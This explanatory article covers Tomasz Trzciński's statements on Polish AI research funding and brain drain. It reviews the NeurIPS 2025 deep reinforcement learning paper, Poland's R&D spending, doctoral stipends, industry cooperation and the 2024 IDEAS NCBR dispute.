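# Tomasz Trzciński on AI research funding and brain drain in Poland

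## Trzciński's career and his public statements on Polish AI research

Tomasz Trzciński is a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology who works on computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with extracting information from images. He is also director of research and development at the IDEAS Research Institute, a state AI institute in Warsaw, and director of ELLIS Unit Warsaw, the local centre of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research centres. Since 2023 he has commented publicly on the funding of Polish AI research, its ties with companies, and the institutions that carry it out. His comments are short, and he made most of them on occasions such as an award or the opening of a new centre.

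Trzciński's statements belong to a longer Polish argument about science budgets. In *Dyrektor NCN* (2022), a report by the Polish Press Agency (PAP), Zbigniew Błocki, then director of the country's main funder of basic research, warned that Poland might face a brain drain without more money for science. He meant that researchers would leave both their universities and the country for places with better conditions. These two kinds of departure may need different remedies, since a computer scientist who moves from a Warsaw faculty to a Warsaw software company has left academic research but not Poland.

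### Education and posts

Trzciński did much of his training abroad. In 2010 he received two master's degrees, one in research on information and communication technologies from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona and one in electronics engineering from the Politecnico di Torino in Turin. He received a doctorate in computer vision from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland in 2014. He also worked for Telefónica in 2010, Qualcomm in 2012 and Google in 2013. These details come from his 2018 speaker biography for AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL.

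At that time he was an assistant professor at the Warsaw University of Technology and a co-owner of the company Tooploox, where he led a team of machine learning researchers and engineers as chief scientist. He has also combined academic and company work more recently. When a paper he co-wrote won an award in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, Solvd's *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Award* described him as the company's chief scientist.

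Sektor 3.0's profile, *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*, gives the fullest account of his career. It lists visiting professorships at Stanford in 2017, which AMLD gave as a visiting scholar position, and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2019 and 2024. It also includes a second company, Comixify, among the firms he co-founded and led. He received the title of professor in 2024. In Poland this is a state title, separate from a university post, which may be why IDEAS NCBR's *Tomasz Trzciński is ELLIS Fellow* (2024) still listed him as an associate professor that December.

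Trzciński led a group at IDEAS NCBR, a state-owned AI research company, on "zero-waste" machine learning, which tries to make models more efficient by reusing computations. In November 2023 the company began hosting Poland's first ELLIS unit, the 41st in the network, with Trzciński as director. At the time he also held an academic post at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The unit had 13 researchers in February 2025 (ELLIS, 2025). Two of them had become ELLIS Fellows the year before, Trzciński and Piotr Sankowski, the computer scientist who initiated IDEAS NCBR. Trzciński's current ELLIS profile, *Tomasz Trzciński*, lists only two affiliations, the IDEAS Research Institute and the Warsaw University of Technology.

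His career affects how much weight his remarks deserve. He has first-hand experience of research in several countries, and he returned to Poland, so his years abroad were not a lasting loss to the country. He also has a stake in much of what he discusses. When he recommends ELLIS or closer work between universities and companies, he is usually speaking for an organisation he helps to run.

### How Poland organises AI research

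Universities train Poland's AI specialists and employ many of its researchers, but their capacity has hardly grown. In an open letter, *List Otwarty Komitetu Informatyki PAN w sprawie inwestycji w kształcenie zaawansowanych kadr* (2024), the informatics committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences reported that student numbers in computing at public universities stayed flat from 2019 to 2022. The committee blamed a shortage of academic teachers, whose number in computing barely changed over the same years. Lack of interest was not the cause, since the AI degree at Poznań University of Technology drew 18.1 candidates for each place in 2023.

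The letter also has figures on quality. Computing accounts for 2.94% of Poland's academic teachers but 10.1% of the Polish scientists (113 of 1,119) on a list of the world's top 2% that Stanford University compiled with the publisher Elsevier. Part of this gap must come from the field itself, since computing makes up 8.98% of the list worldwide. The fairer comparison is between 10.1% and 8.98%, a modest lead. For AI and image processing alone, the Polish share is 8.13%, against 6.09% worldwide. The committee was arguing for more money. The letter contains no statement by Trzciński.

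Grants for basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a product, come mainly from the National Science Centre (NCN), which has awarded them through peer-reviewed competitions since 2010. In its *Resolution of 09.10.2024 on supporting the appeal of the Council* (2024), the governing body of IBB PAS, a Warsaw biochemistry institute, called NCN the most important source of money for basic research in Poland and noted that it follows the model of the European Research Council. According to NCN's *Webinar* (2026), the agency has funded 34,000 projects worth nearly PLN 19.75 billion, or about PLN 580,000 a project. None of that money is set aside for AI. Poland has no dedicated programme for basic research in computing, as Komitet Informatyki PAN complained, so AI researchers enter the same competitions as researchers in other fields. Three members of Trzciński's unit had won NCN grants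 by early 2025, including Łukasz Kuciński, whose project was on using debate between language models to keep them in line with human values.

A separate agency, the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), funds applied research. It works with companies as well as scientists and runs defence programmes. In 2021, NCBR set up IDEAS NCBR, a non-profit company, to do research and commercialise the results. A dispute over the company's management in 2024 led the government to announce a separate institute, according to TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry*. The new IDEAS Research Institute answers to the ministers for digital affairs and national defence, and Sankowski is its director.

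Other funding comes from the European Union and from bodies such as the Foundation for Polish Science, which awarded PLN 30 million over four years to the centre described in University of Warsaw's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Life Sciences Centre*. A research group may draw on several of these sources. In 2024 ELLIS Unit Warsaw had money from IDEAS NCBR, NCN and European grants, and was seeking more from companies, according to Science|Business' *Warsaw hub aims for ‘lighthouse role’ in AI energy efficiency* (2024).

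### What Trzciński has said, and when

His printed statements on Polish AI research run from November 2023 to November 2026.

- 7 November 2023, the launch of ELLIS Unit Warsaw. As its director, Trzciński described the unit as "uniquely bridging the gap between academia and industry in Poland", and as a link between AI researchers in Western and Eastern Europe. The remarks are in the announcement by IDEAS NCBR (2023).
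- The same week, in Emerging Europe's *The Warsaw AI research hub aiming to bridge the gap*. Speaking for both the unit and IDEAS NCBR, he pointed to the papers that the company's teams had placed at major conferences within two years of its founding. In the development of AI, he concluded, "we are no longer behind the world leaders".
- 31 January 2024, the date of a report by IDEAS NCBR (2024) on the Horizon Europe Info Day, an event about the EU's research programme. Speaking as a group leader at the company, he warned that hype about AI could end in a lack of money for research. He also talked about what institutions gain from cooperating through ELLIS.
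- 17 July 2024, an interview with Science|Business, an outlet that covers research policy. As unit director he argued that Poland's entry into ELLIS helped with applications for EU grants. He also wanted the unit to connect business with academia and to recruit doctoral students from around the world.
- 6 February 2025, a profile of the unit by ELLIS. His one quoted sentence, about connecting business and academia, repeats the July 2024 interview almost word for word.
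- December 2025, an interview with the Polish Press Agency about the NeurIPS award, published in English as Science in Poland's *Leap in AI development. Polish researchers break impasse in reinforcement learning*. As a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology, he called Polish funding for science and basic research insufficient.
- Also after the award, in Warsaw University of Technology's *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Awards in the Hands of Our Researchers* (2025). He attributed the winning paper to a partnership with Princeton University, and said that this would have been impossible without the doctoral student Michał Bortkiewicz.
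- 18 November 2026, in Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The IDEAS Research Institute had joined the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a virtual institute that had just won an EU competition. As the institute's director of research and development and head of the ELLIS unit, Trzciński expected membership to bring access to shared European research funding and to a network of leading scientists.

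Only two of these statements, the interviews of July 2024 and December 2025, come from conversations with journalists. His employer wrote the account of the Info Day, and nearly everything else is a quotation in an institution's own announcement or in news based on one. The exact wording of such texts is a weak basis for argument. For example, the November 2023 launch statement exists in two English versions, which probably come from a single prepared text. In one, the unit will be a "beacon of excellence" that connects academia with industry, and in the other, a "benchmark for scientific excellence" that connects academia with business.

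Trzciński made the boldest claim in the list, that Poland was no longer behind the world leaders, at a launch, and he had a reason to be upbeat. He based this claim about the whole country on acceptance at leading conferences, which is evidence only that one company's teams, those at IDEAS NCBR, were doing competitive work. The committee's figures cover the whole country and suggest a relative strength in AI, but they compare AI with other Polish fields and cannot show how far Poland is from the United States or China. His complaint about funding two years later does not contradict the earlier claim, since a country can produce good papers with poor funding.

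He has probably said more in recordings. The directory Podcast Details lists conversations with him about science and business from February 2020 and October 2021. Its most relevant entry is for a 38-minute episode of the podcast *Szerszy kontekst AI* ("The wider context of AI") from 12 January 2024, on how studying abroad helps a scientific career. The advertised questions include how research in Poland differs from research in the West, and whether anyone can do world-class AI research in Poland. The entry doesn't include his answers, so it is not evidence of his views.

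Trzciński does not discuss in any of the printed statements why researchers leave Poland, why they leave universities for companies, or how many do. Nor do the statements mention doctoral stipends or academic pay, specify how much money NCN or NCBR should receive, propose reforms to either agency, or comment on the 2024 dispute at IDEAS NCBR, where he led a research group. The closest he comes to discussing the migration of researchers is saying that he wants to bring doctoral students from other countries to Warsaw.

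## Research funding and the 2025 NeurIPS award

Trzciński commented most directly on funding in the December 2025 interview about the NeurIPS award. He told Science in Poland that Polish funding for science and basic research is "insufficient and not comparable to other developed ...", but that people in Poland can still challenge accepted ideas and discover things nobody has thought of before. Spending statistics can show how Poland's funding compares with that of other countries, but not how much would be enough. His claim about discovery depends on what the winning paper achieved and how much of the work was Polish.

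### The winning paper

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and gradually comes to favour actions that led to rewards. A neural network chooses each action by passing what the agent observes through a series of layers, and more layers allow more complicated processing. Some language and image models have hundreds of layers. Networks in reinforcement learning usually have between two and five, according to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025).

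The usual explanation is that feedback is scarce. An agent may take hundreds of steps and then learn only whether it reached its goal, which is very little information for adjusting a large network. Earlier teams that added layers reported small gains or worse results. Trzciński said in the interview that in those attempts "the algorithm would get lost and the model stopped training".

The team's answer was to get more learning out of the same experience. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, an algorithm from 2022 that needs neither rewards nor human demonstrations. One network turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. The distance between the two lists gives a score, *f*, for how well the action serves the goal. Training is then a matching exercise: for each situation *s* and action *a*, the networks must pick out the state *g* that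 the agent really did reach later from among states taken from other attempts. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

It is small when the true later state scores far above the others. Even a failed attempt supplies examples, because the agent always reaches some state. These scoring networks form the "critic", and another network, the "actor", learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

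Depth also required standard parts from other areas of machine learning. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn a correction. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. The team also used Swish, a smooth function that transforms each layer's output. Results got much worse without layer normalisation, or with the more common ReLU function in place of Swish. Fast simulators running on graphics processors supplied the large amounts of data.

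The tests covered ten simulated tasks, in which a robot arm moved objects or a walking robot tried to reach a target. The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to 64 raised the score from 308 to 762 on an easy arm task and from 12.6 to 649 on the basic humanoid task. The paper's stated range of gains is 2- to 50-fold, although its full results run from 1.8-fold to 1,051-fold. The largest multiples partly reflect how badly the shallow networks did. In a U-shaped maze, the humanoid improved 50-fold but still spent only 159 of the 1,000 steps near the goal.

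Behaviour changed abruptly as the networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent collapsed at the wall, while a 256-layer agent vaulted over it without having been shown how.

Only the critic had 1,024 layers. The team kept the actor at 512 because its training broke down at the start when it was any deeper. The method also works in fewer settings than the press coverage implied. Several standard algorithms gained nothing from more than four layers. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data instead of exploring for themselves, extra depth sharply reduced performance in two of three environments.

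NeurIPS (2025) named the Warsaw and Princeton paper one of four best papers, from more than 20,000 submissions. It also named three runners-up, for a total of seven award winners, although Science in Poland reported five. The selection committee praised the paper for challenging the assumption that reinforcement learning provides too little information to train large networks.

### Who led the work and who paid for it

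Three of the five authors, Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali and Benjamin Eysenbach, were at Princeton, and Science in Poland names Eysenbach as the project's leader. Princeton University (2025) lists the paper among its work at the conference. But the Warsaw contribution was substantial, because all the main experiments ran on JaxGCRL, a set of test tasks and software that the doctoral student Michał Bortkiewicz had developed with colleagues, including Eysenbach. Trzciński pointed to this earlier work when Warsaw University of Technology announced the award.

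The paper's acknowledgements list three funding sources, without amounts: an NCN grant, the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, and the Warsaw University of Technology's excellence programme. The only acknowledgement for computing is to the staff of Princeton Research Computing, so much of the training probably ran on Princeton's machines.

That help matters because deeper networks take much longer to train. One training run in the humanoid's U-shaped maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. Wang and colleagues went no deeper because they lacked computing power. For the same reason, they repeated most experiments only three times, compared with five for the main results. The Warsaw university names the cost of computing and collecting data as the main limit on going further.

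Trzciński claimed only that important discoveries are possible in Poland, and one good example is strong evidence for that. It does not show how often such discoveries happen, or how many promising projects Polish groups have dropped for lack of money. Because the group had an American partner with money and computers, the paper is better evidence for the value of international collaboration than for what Polish funding can achieve alone.

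Another of the four best papers compared more than 30 variants of large language models. The NeurIPS committee wrote that such work is "possible only with access to industrial scale computing resources". Researchers with modest means can do excellent work on questions that they can test with small simulated robots, but they cannot study many other questions in AI because ingenuity cannot replace those resources.

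### Poland's research spending

Polish debate often confuses two measures of research and development (R&D) funding. Total R&D spending includes what companies spend, while government R&D budgets cover only public money. According to XYZ's *3% of GDP for science?*, total R&D spending in 2024 was 1.41% of GDP in Poland and 2.24% in the EU. Government R&D budgets in 2023 were 0.46% of GDP in Poland and 0.73% in the EU (European Commission, 2025). On both measures, Poland was at about 63% of the EU level.

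Two months before Trzciński spoke, Statistics Poland's *Research and experimental development in Poland in 2024* (2025) reported that total R&D spending had fallen by 3.1%, and from 1.56% of GDP to 1.41%. Spending recovered in 2025, rising by 14.2% to PLN 58.8 billion, or 1.50% of GDP, according to figures from the same office reported in Nauka w Polsce's *GUS* (2026). Companies accounted for most of this, and their R&D spending grew by 17.1%. The government financed 32.7% of the total, or about 0.49% of GDP. EU governments allocated 0.69% of GDP to R&D that year, according to Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026). The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the first measures money spent and the second money budgeted.

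Trzciński's complaint holds against the EU average, but "not comparable to other developed countries" goes too far, because Italy and Spain spend about 1.4–1.5% of GDP on R&D, much the same as Poland. Sweden spends far more, at 3.6%, as Science|Business reported. The more awkward comparison for Poland is with Czechia, Slovenia and Estonia, which spend between 1.8% and 2.2%.

XYZ is more favourable, noting that Poland's total research spending has more than doubled from 0.66% of GDP in 2009, and that only Belgium and Greece have added more percentage points since then. Spending is also about what one would expect for a country with Poland's income per person, although the public part is slightly low. This is a fair reply to the claim that Poland neglects research by the standards of its peers, but a weaker one to Trzciński, who was comparing Poland with developed countries in general, many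 of them richer. XYZ also sees room for a gradual rise in public spending and favours more money for NCN.

Poland Insight's *Polish Scientists Call for Budget Revision* reports that Piotr Sankowski, now Trzciński's director at the IDEAS Research Institute, said government spending on science fell from 1.27% of GDP in 2005 to 1.02%, but it does not say where he said this. The 2005 figure cannot be for research alone, because all Polish R&D spending, public and private, came to about 0.55% of GDP in 2004, according to PFR, the Polish Development Fund.

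Sankowski's numbers probably cover the whole state budget for science and higher education, including teaching. Nauka w Polsce's *Nakłady na naukę i szkolnictwo wyższe większe o 2,6 mld zł* (2026) reports that the draft budget for 2027 allocates PLN 46.2 billion to the two together, or 1.05% of GDP. If Sankowski's numbers do include teaching, the decline may be real, but it covers much more than research spending, and comparing 1.02% with the EU's 2.24% would be wrong.

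A newspaper report on that budget seems to contain the same confusion. Nowakowska (2026), in *Budżet 2027*, wrote that spending on science and higher education would rise by PLN 2.6 billion while its share of GDP fell from 1.4% to 1.05%. Both could be true only if the Polish economy grew by about 40% in a year, so the 1.4% is presumably total R&D spending.

### NCN's budget

None of these measures isolates basic research, which Trzciński singled out. The closest measure is the budget of NCN, the main funder of basic research. In late 2025 the government planned to freeze that budget for 2026, and NCN's council said the agency needed PLN 400 million more. An appeal published by FNP, the Foundation for Polish Science, argued that the freeze on science funding was a real-terms cut. Trzciński's complaint about basic research matched what NCN was saying at the time.

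The government has since included the additional PLN 400 million for NCN in its draft budget for 2027, bringing the total to PLN 2.083 billion, Nauka w Polsce reported in *Karpacz/ Dyrektor NCN o dodatkowych 400 mln zł* (2026). NCN's director, Krzysztof Jóźwiak, welcomed the rise of about 24% but said that needs were still greater. Even with the increase, NCN would receive less than 5% of the budget for science and higher education, or about 0.05% of GDP.

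Campaigners who want Poland to spend 3% of GDP on R&D had asked for PLN 1 billion more for NCN, and then for its budget to grow enough to raise the share of applications it funds to 25%.

In September 2026 NCN's council also set a yearly limit on applications for each project leader and tied repeat grants in one competition, OPUS, to taking part in European Research Council competitions. The council said the restrictions might be temporary, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Zmiany w konkursach NCN; m.in. roczny limit wniosków dla kierownika projektu* (2026). More than 100 people had already signed a petition against the plan. Magdalena Krzymowska, who chairs the Polish Academy of Sciences' committee on molecular cell biology, warned that it would lower the quality of projects and hold back leading teams, as Nauka w Polsce's *Spór o nowe zasady grantowe NCN. Badacze ostrzegają przed patologiami*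 (2026) reported.

The limits now make the success rate a poor measure of whether the new money reaches basic research. If researchers submit fewer applications, the rate rises even when NCN funds the same number of projects. The number and size of its grants will be a better measure.

### The warning about hype

In January 2024, Trzciński had raised a different concern about funding: hype could lead people to expect far more of AI than it can do, after which society would be disappointed and research would lose its funding. IDEAS NCBR published this as a single sentence, without saying which funders he meant or how soon he thought this might happen.

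The first step now looks less likely. AI has advanced very quickly since he spoke, and by late 2026 the best systems were doing long software tasks and research mathematics that no system could do in early 2024. Some expectations that seemed inflated then have proved reasonable. But expectations can rise along with capabilities. In the award interview, Trzciński himself said he hoped for new medical treatments and AI models that improve themselves, based on a method his team had tested on simulated robots. These hopes go far beyond what the experiments showed.

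EU governments' R&D budgets grew by 2.4% in 2025, and Polish R&D grew much faster. These totals show no sign that any public disappointment with AI has reduced research funding, but they cover every field, so funding for AI could still have fallen.

Polish researchers did face tighter funding in 2026, when NCN's budget stayed the same. This affected all disciplines, and the arguments about it concerned the state's finances, not disappointment with AI. Komitet Biologii Molekularnej Komórki PAN (2025), the committee that Krzymowska chairs, told the prime minister that defence needs and rising debt could not justify cuts to science. Grants for AI research in Poland were losing value while AI was booming, a possibility that Trzciński's warning does not cover.

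## Brain drain, doctoral pay and links with companies

Tight grant budgets may also affect who stays in research. Brain drain can mean that researchers emigrate, leave a university for a Polish company, or stay in Poland but work for a foreign firm.

Poland loses something different with each of these moves. When a researcher emigrates, the country loses them entirely, at least for a while. Wojciech Zaremba, for example, studied mathematics and computer science in Warsaw and later co-founded OpenAI. The rector quoted in University of Warsaw's *Dr Wojciech Zaremba visits Poland* found such success encouraging and hoped to welcome him back. When a researcher joins a Polish company, universities lose a teacher and perhaps published research, but the skills stay in the Polish economy. Someone who works in Warsaw for a foreign firm still pays Polish taxes and may train local colleagues, but the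 firm usually owns what they invent.

Trzciński's career shows how a simple count can mislead. A count of Polish talent abroad would have included him in 2013, when he worked for Google and had not yet finished his doctorate in Lausanne. By 2015 he had a post at the Warsaw University of Technology, according to NEXT Canada's *Tomasz Trzcinski*, which he held alongside his job at Tooploox. A count of researchers working for companies would then also have included him, although he had not left the university.

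One career cannot show how often researchers return to Poland. Those who settle abroad do not direct institutes in Warsaw, so judging by the best-known careers in Poland makes returning look more common than it is.

### How many leave

In *Odpowiedź na interpelację nr 16961* (2026), a reply to five members of parliament, Poland's science ministry (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego) confirmed that it collects no data on how many Polish researchers work abroad and does no detailed analysis of why they leave. Emigrants do not have to declare where they will work, and the ministry thinks compulsory tracking would raise serious legal doubts. It listed likely causes, including higher pay, better research funding and access to modern equipment. These are plausible, but without a detailed analysis the ministry cannot tell which matters most.

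Others have relied on impressions. Leszek Pacholski, a mathematician, computer scientist and former rector of the University of Wrocław, said in Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Pacholski* (2026) that half of the best graduates of Poland's specialist maths and physics classes work abroad, many of them in AI and advanced computing. He gave no source, but as an example he described a wedding party near Wrocław where most of the guests were flying back the next day to places such as London, California and Switzerland. They had been classmates in one of the best classes at the city's best secondary school, so they were hardly typical even of good students.

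The virologist Krzysztof Pyrć is less worried. He told Radio Kraków that brain drain, in the sense of emigration, is a smaller problem than it was 20 years ago, when nearly everyone he knew had left. He came back, partly because the Foundation for Polish Science paid for much of his return, and he sees no harm in people leaving straight after their studies. He and Pacholski may both be right, since Pacholski was talking about talented school-leavers, most of whom never become researchers, and Pyrć was talking about scientific careers.

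The ministry's main return programme, Polskie Powroty ("Polish Returns"), supported 92 people across all disciplines in its calls from 2018 to 2024. The first call brought back 21 and each of the last two brought back 11. The programme pays the returning scientist and a small team, and adds a starter grant from NCN or NCBR for the first 18 months.

In the most recent of these calls, 43 people applied and 11 received funding. The ministry nevertheless considers its return programmes sufficient, and said it would think about adding money if interest grew. Some of the 32 rejected applications may have been weak, but turning down three-quarters of applicants suggests that money already limits the number of returns, unless most of those rejected came back anyway. The ministry gave no figures on how many did, or on how many of the 92 stayed in Poland after their funding ended.

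The best figure for AI comes from Müller and Tomczyńska, who found in *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce* that half of those who defended an AI doctorate in Poland between 1999 and 2018 had stayed in the science sector. They used national databases and identified AI theses with a list of 294 keywords. Their figure does not separate emigrants from people who joined a company in Poland. Because the databases cover Polish institutions, a graduate who became a professor in Zurich would probably count as having left science. The 50% figure is not necessarily alarming, since many people take a doctorate in order to work in industry and no country needs every doctoral graduate to become an academic.

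Who leaves matters more than how many leave. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper that modelled moves from universities to industry using data from nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years in. The ratio can be this large even if few people in either group move, and the data are not specific to Poland. But if Polish companies recruit in the same way, counting departures will understate what universities lose.

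The foundation Forum STEM is surveying young people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics about why they leave Poland and what would make them stay or return. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Ankieta i badanie „Drenaż talentów STEM”* (2026), more than 1,350 people had replied by late November, the target is at least 2,000, and the survey stays open until 6 January 2027. There are no results yet. The Deloitte Polska foundation is helping to pay for the survey.

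Julia Kwaśniewska, the president of Forum STEM, sees emigration as a problem only when people leave because they have too few opportunities at home. That is a sensible distinction, and the questions about pay, equipment and research funding in Forum STEM's questionnaire should help to draw it. But anyone with the link can fill it in, and people who have thought about leaving are more likely to do so, so the results will be better evidence of why people leave than of how many leave.

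### Doctoral pay

Doctoral students have to choose between research and a company earlier than other researchers do, and on worse terms. In November 2026 Piotr Sankowski, the director of the IDEAS Research Institute, told *Forbes* that doctoral stipends in Poland are PLN 3,466.90 a month before deductions, less than the minimum wage. Money.pl reported the remark in *"Balkon utrzyma rodzinę". Naukowiec mówi o pensji doktorantów* (2026).

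The doctoral stipend is 72% of the 2026 minimum wage, which is PLN 4,806 gross. A student who left the doctorate for a full-time minimum-wage job would earn about PLN 1,340 more a month before deductions. The difference in take-home pay is smaller because doctoral stipends are exempt from income tax.

Sankowski's figure applies only to the first part of a doctorate. Poland's 2018 law on higher education sets the minimum stipend at 37% of a professor's basic pay until the mid-term review and 57% after it. PLN 3,466.90 is exactly 37% of PLN 9,370. If that is a professor's basic pay, the later minimum is about PLN 5,341, or 11% above the minimum wage. A doctoral school or a grant can pay more. So Sankowski was right about new doctoral students on the minimum stipend, and starting pay matters to people deciding whether to begin a doctorate.

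A computing graduate who turns down a doctorate can expect to earn more than the minimum wage. Müller and Tomczyńska found that graduates of AI-related courses earned 36% more than other graduates in their first year after graduating. Scientists interviewed for the same research project described pay in business as many times higher than in science. Both findings date from 2019, and neither includes a salary figure to compare with today's stipend, but they suggest that raising stipends to the minimum wage would remove an embarrassment without making a doctorate competitive with a job in industry. Universities would still have to offer something else, such as interesting problems or the freedom to publish.

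The low rate is also at odds with a national policy document that aims to double the number of AI doctorates. Commenting on that document, Komitet Informatyki PAN (2026) asked for a national doctoral programme, run by a network of the best universities and academy institutes and modelled on the ELLIS doctoral programme and Mila in Montreal. Better supervision and contacts abroad would make a Polish doctorate more attractive, but students would still have to live on the low rate for the first two years.

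### What AI researchers said about business

The fullest Polish evidence on AI researchers and companies comes from a study that OPI PIB, a state institute, carried out for the science ministry in 2019. The institute invited 64,016 people at universities and research institutes to complete an online questionnaire, and 4,006 (about 6%) did. Of these, 554 developed AI methods and another 1,054 used AI in their research or worked on related questions. The institute also interviewed nine scientists at length.

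RAD-on's *Rozwój sztucznej inteligencji w sektorze nauki w Polsce* (2020) reports that 61% of respondents who had worked with business in the previous three years saw companies draining AI specialists from science as a problem, compared with 52% of those who had not. Brain drain here means the loss of researchers to companies in Poland or elsewhere.

About 400 of the respondents had worked with business and about 1,200 had not, so the difference is probably too large to be chance, but its meaning is unclear. People who work with companies may see more colleagues leave, or may be the ones companies try to hire. The survey measured opinion and did not count departures. Only 6% of those invited responded, and they may have felt more strongly about the subject than those who did not. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed.

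About 45% of specialists who developed AI methods had done AI work in a business setting, compared with 15% of those who only used AI or studied its effects. The obstacles to cooperation that the developers named included a lack of investors who understood AI (76%), poor support for technology transfer in their own institutions (72%), and companies' reluctance to adopt new solutions (67%).

The interviews suggest how weak cooperation with companies can lead universities to lose staff. Small Polish companies could not afford risky research, and many firms preferred ready-made products from corporations such as Google and IBM. Large innovative companies wanted research, but they set up their own centres and hired the scientists. One interviewee put this down to universities' reputation for bureaucracy, saying that a company that wanted AI would rather employ a talented researcher than sign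 a contract with the researcher's faculty.

### When cooperation keeps researchers

A joint post can spare researchers this all-or-nothing choice by letting them earn a company salary for part of the week and keep teaching for the rest. The scientists in the OPI PIB interviews liked the idea but found it hard to do in Poland, where colleagues looked down on part-time academics. An institution had told one of them to work full-time or leave, a rule that pushes out researchers who also have a company job.

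Trzciński's years at Tooploox are an example of the arrangement working. The company builds AI software for clients. According to its job advert *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, it has nearly 200 specialists, including a research and development team of more than 40 engineers, many with doctorates, and has published over 15 research papers. An advert will show a company at its best, but the papers are a good sign because they mean that at least some staff could keep an academic record and return to a university later. However, universities might have wanted to employ those engineers with doctorates, so the same company could keep one professor in Polish academic life while drawing others out of it.

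As a co-owner who led the research team, he was also in a much stronger position than most academics who work with companies. The interviewees in the 2019 study more often felt like subcontractors. Once a project ended, the rights to the results passed to the company, and confidentiality often prevented the scientists from publishing in full. Because universities judge researchers mainly by their publications, such a contract brings in money but may hurt a scientist's chances of promotion. That gives scientists who enjoy the work a reason to join the company outright. Agreeing at the start on who owns the results and what the scientists may publish would remove much of that pressure, and one interviewee said this was possible.

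Public programmes, including NCBR's, funded companies' research projects with scientific partners, and interviewees described firms that took on a partner only to qualify. One scientist had stopped reading companies' requests for quotes after finding that firms sent them at the last minute and had already chosen whom to hire. Another described a company that would accept whatever the scientists delivered because it wanted the rest of the grant. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this was, but such cases make the number of joint projects, or the money spent on them, a poor guide to whether Polish science and business are working more closely together.

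Companies can also support research without hiring the researcher. In November 2026 the University of Warsaw received $1 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and $100,000 in cloud computing credits, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Uniwersytet Warszawski otrzymał od Google.org milion dolarów grantu na rozwój AI* (2026). Sankowski, who remains at the university, will lead the two-year project on AI for the natural and medical sciences. Such grants help keep a research group together, but this one lasts only until the end of 2028.

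### Patents and the proposals of November 2026

At the launch of the ELLIS unit, Trzciński spoke in general terms about connecting academia and business. In a debate reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Polskiej nauce musi się opłacać współpraca z biznesem* (2026), Mariusz-Jan Radło, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, presented a pilot study of more than 11,500 Polish patents from 2019 to 2023. In the study, manufacturing companies earned about PLN 7 million for each patent they commercialised, research institutes several hundred thousand, and universities only a few thousand.

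The gap is enormous, but it is weak evidence that universities waste their money. A manufacturer can earn from every product that uses an invention, while a university normally gets a fee for a licence or a sale. Maria Mrówczyńska, a deputy science minister, objected to judging universities and companies by the same measure because some research produces benefits only after many years. Aleksandra Kolano-Burian, who runs a materials research centre, added that companies often prefer to keep joint inventions secret instead of patenting them. Patents are an even worse measure for AI, where important work is often published as a paper and code, as the NeurIPS project was.

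Radło's more useful finding may be that 80% of the barriers universities named amounted to a lack of demand for their technology. That fits what AI researchers said in 2019 about companies buying from abroad. If the finding is right, the ministry's plan to reward academics for more patents will produce more unused patents.

Mrówczyńska also described a planned two-year leave for scientists who start a company, with a guaranteed return to their old post. The moderator asked what would happen if they liked business too much to come back, and Mrówczyńska did not see this as a problem. The leave would make starting a company less risky, and some scientists who would otherwise leave universities for good could return. It would do little for someone who wants to work at a university and a company at the same time, as Trzciński did.

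Marek Pawełczyk, rector of the Silesian University of Technology, proposed a third academic career path, alongside research and teaching, on which people could win promotion for work with industry. This would address the complaint that commercial work counts for little in a university career. Its success would depend on how universities judged that work, because if they only counted contracts, they would also reward staged projects.

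Participants also wanted funders to assess projects stage by stage. Kolano-Burian said that scientists are afraid to stop a failing project because they may have to return the money. Small firms had the same fear in 2019, and one interviewee knew of a company that had gone bankrupt after missing a project deadline. Letting both sides stop early without a penalty would make honest cooperation safer and cost less than funding projects that everyone involved already expects to fail.

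## IDEAS, ELLIS and proposals for institutional support

A researcher deciding whether to stay in Poland also needs an employer that will last. IDEAS NCBR, where Trzciński led a group, grew quickly after NCBR set it up in 2021. In an interview publicised in June 2024, its chief executive, Piotr Sankowski, said it employed more than 100 researchers, including over 40 doctoral candidates (IDEAS NCBR, 2024). By October the company was in crisis because Sankowski had lost his post.

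### The dispute over IDEAS NCBR

Accounts differ on when Sankowski was replaced. TVP World says it was in June 2024, but IDEAS still called him its chief executive on 21 June. Maciej Gdula, then a deputy science minister, told Radio Kraków at the start of the academic year that Sankowski's term had ended in June and that Sankowski had then lost the competition for the next one. The protests peaked around the beginning of October. His term therefore probably ended in June, and the result of the competition came later.

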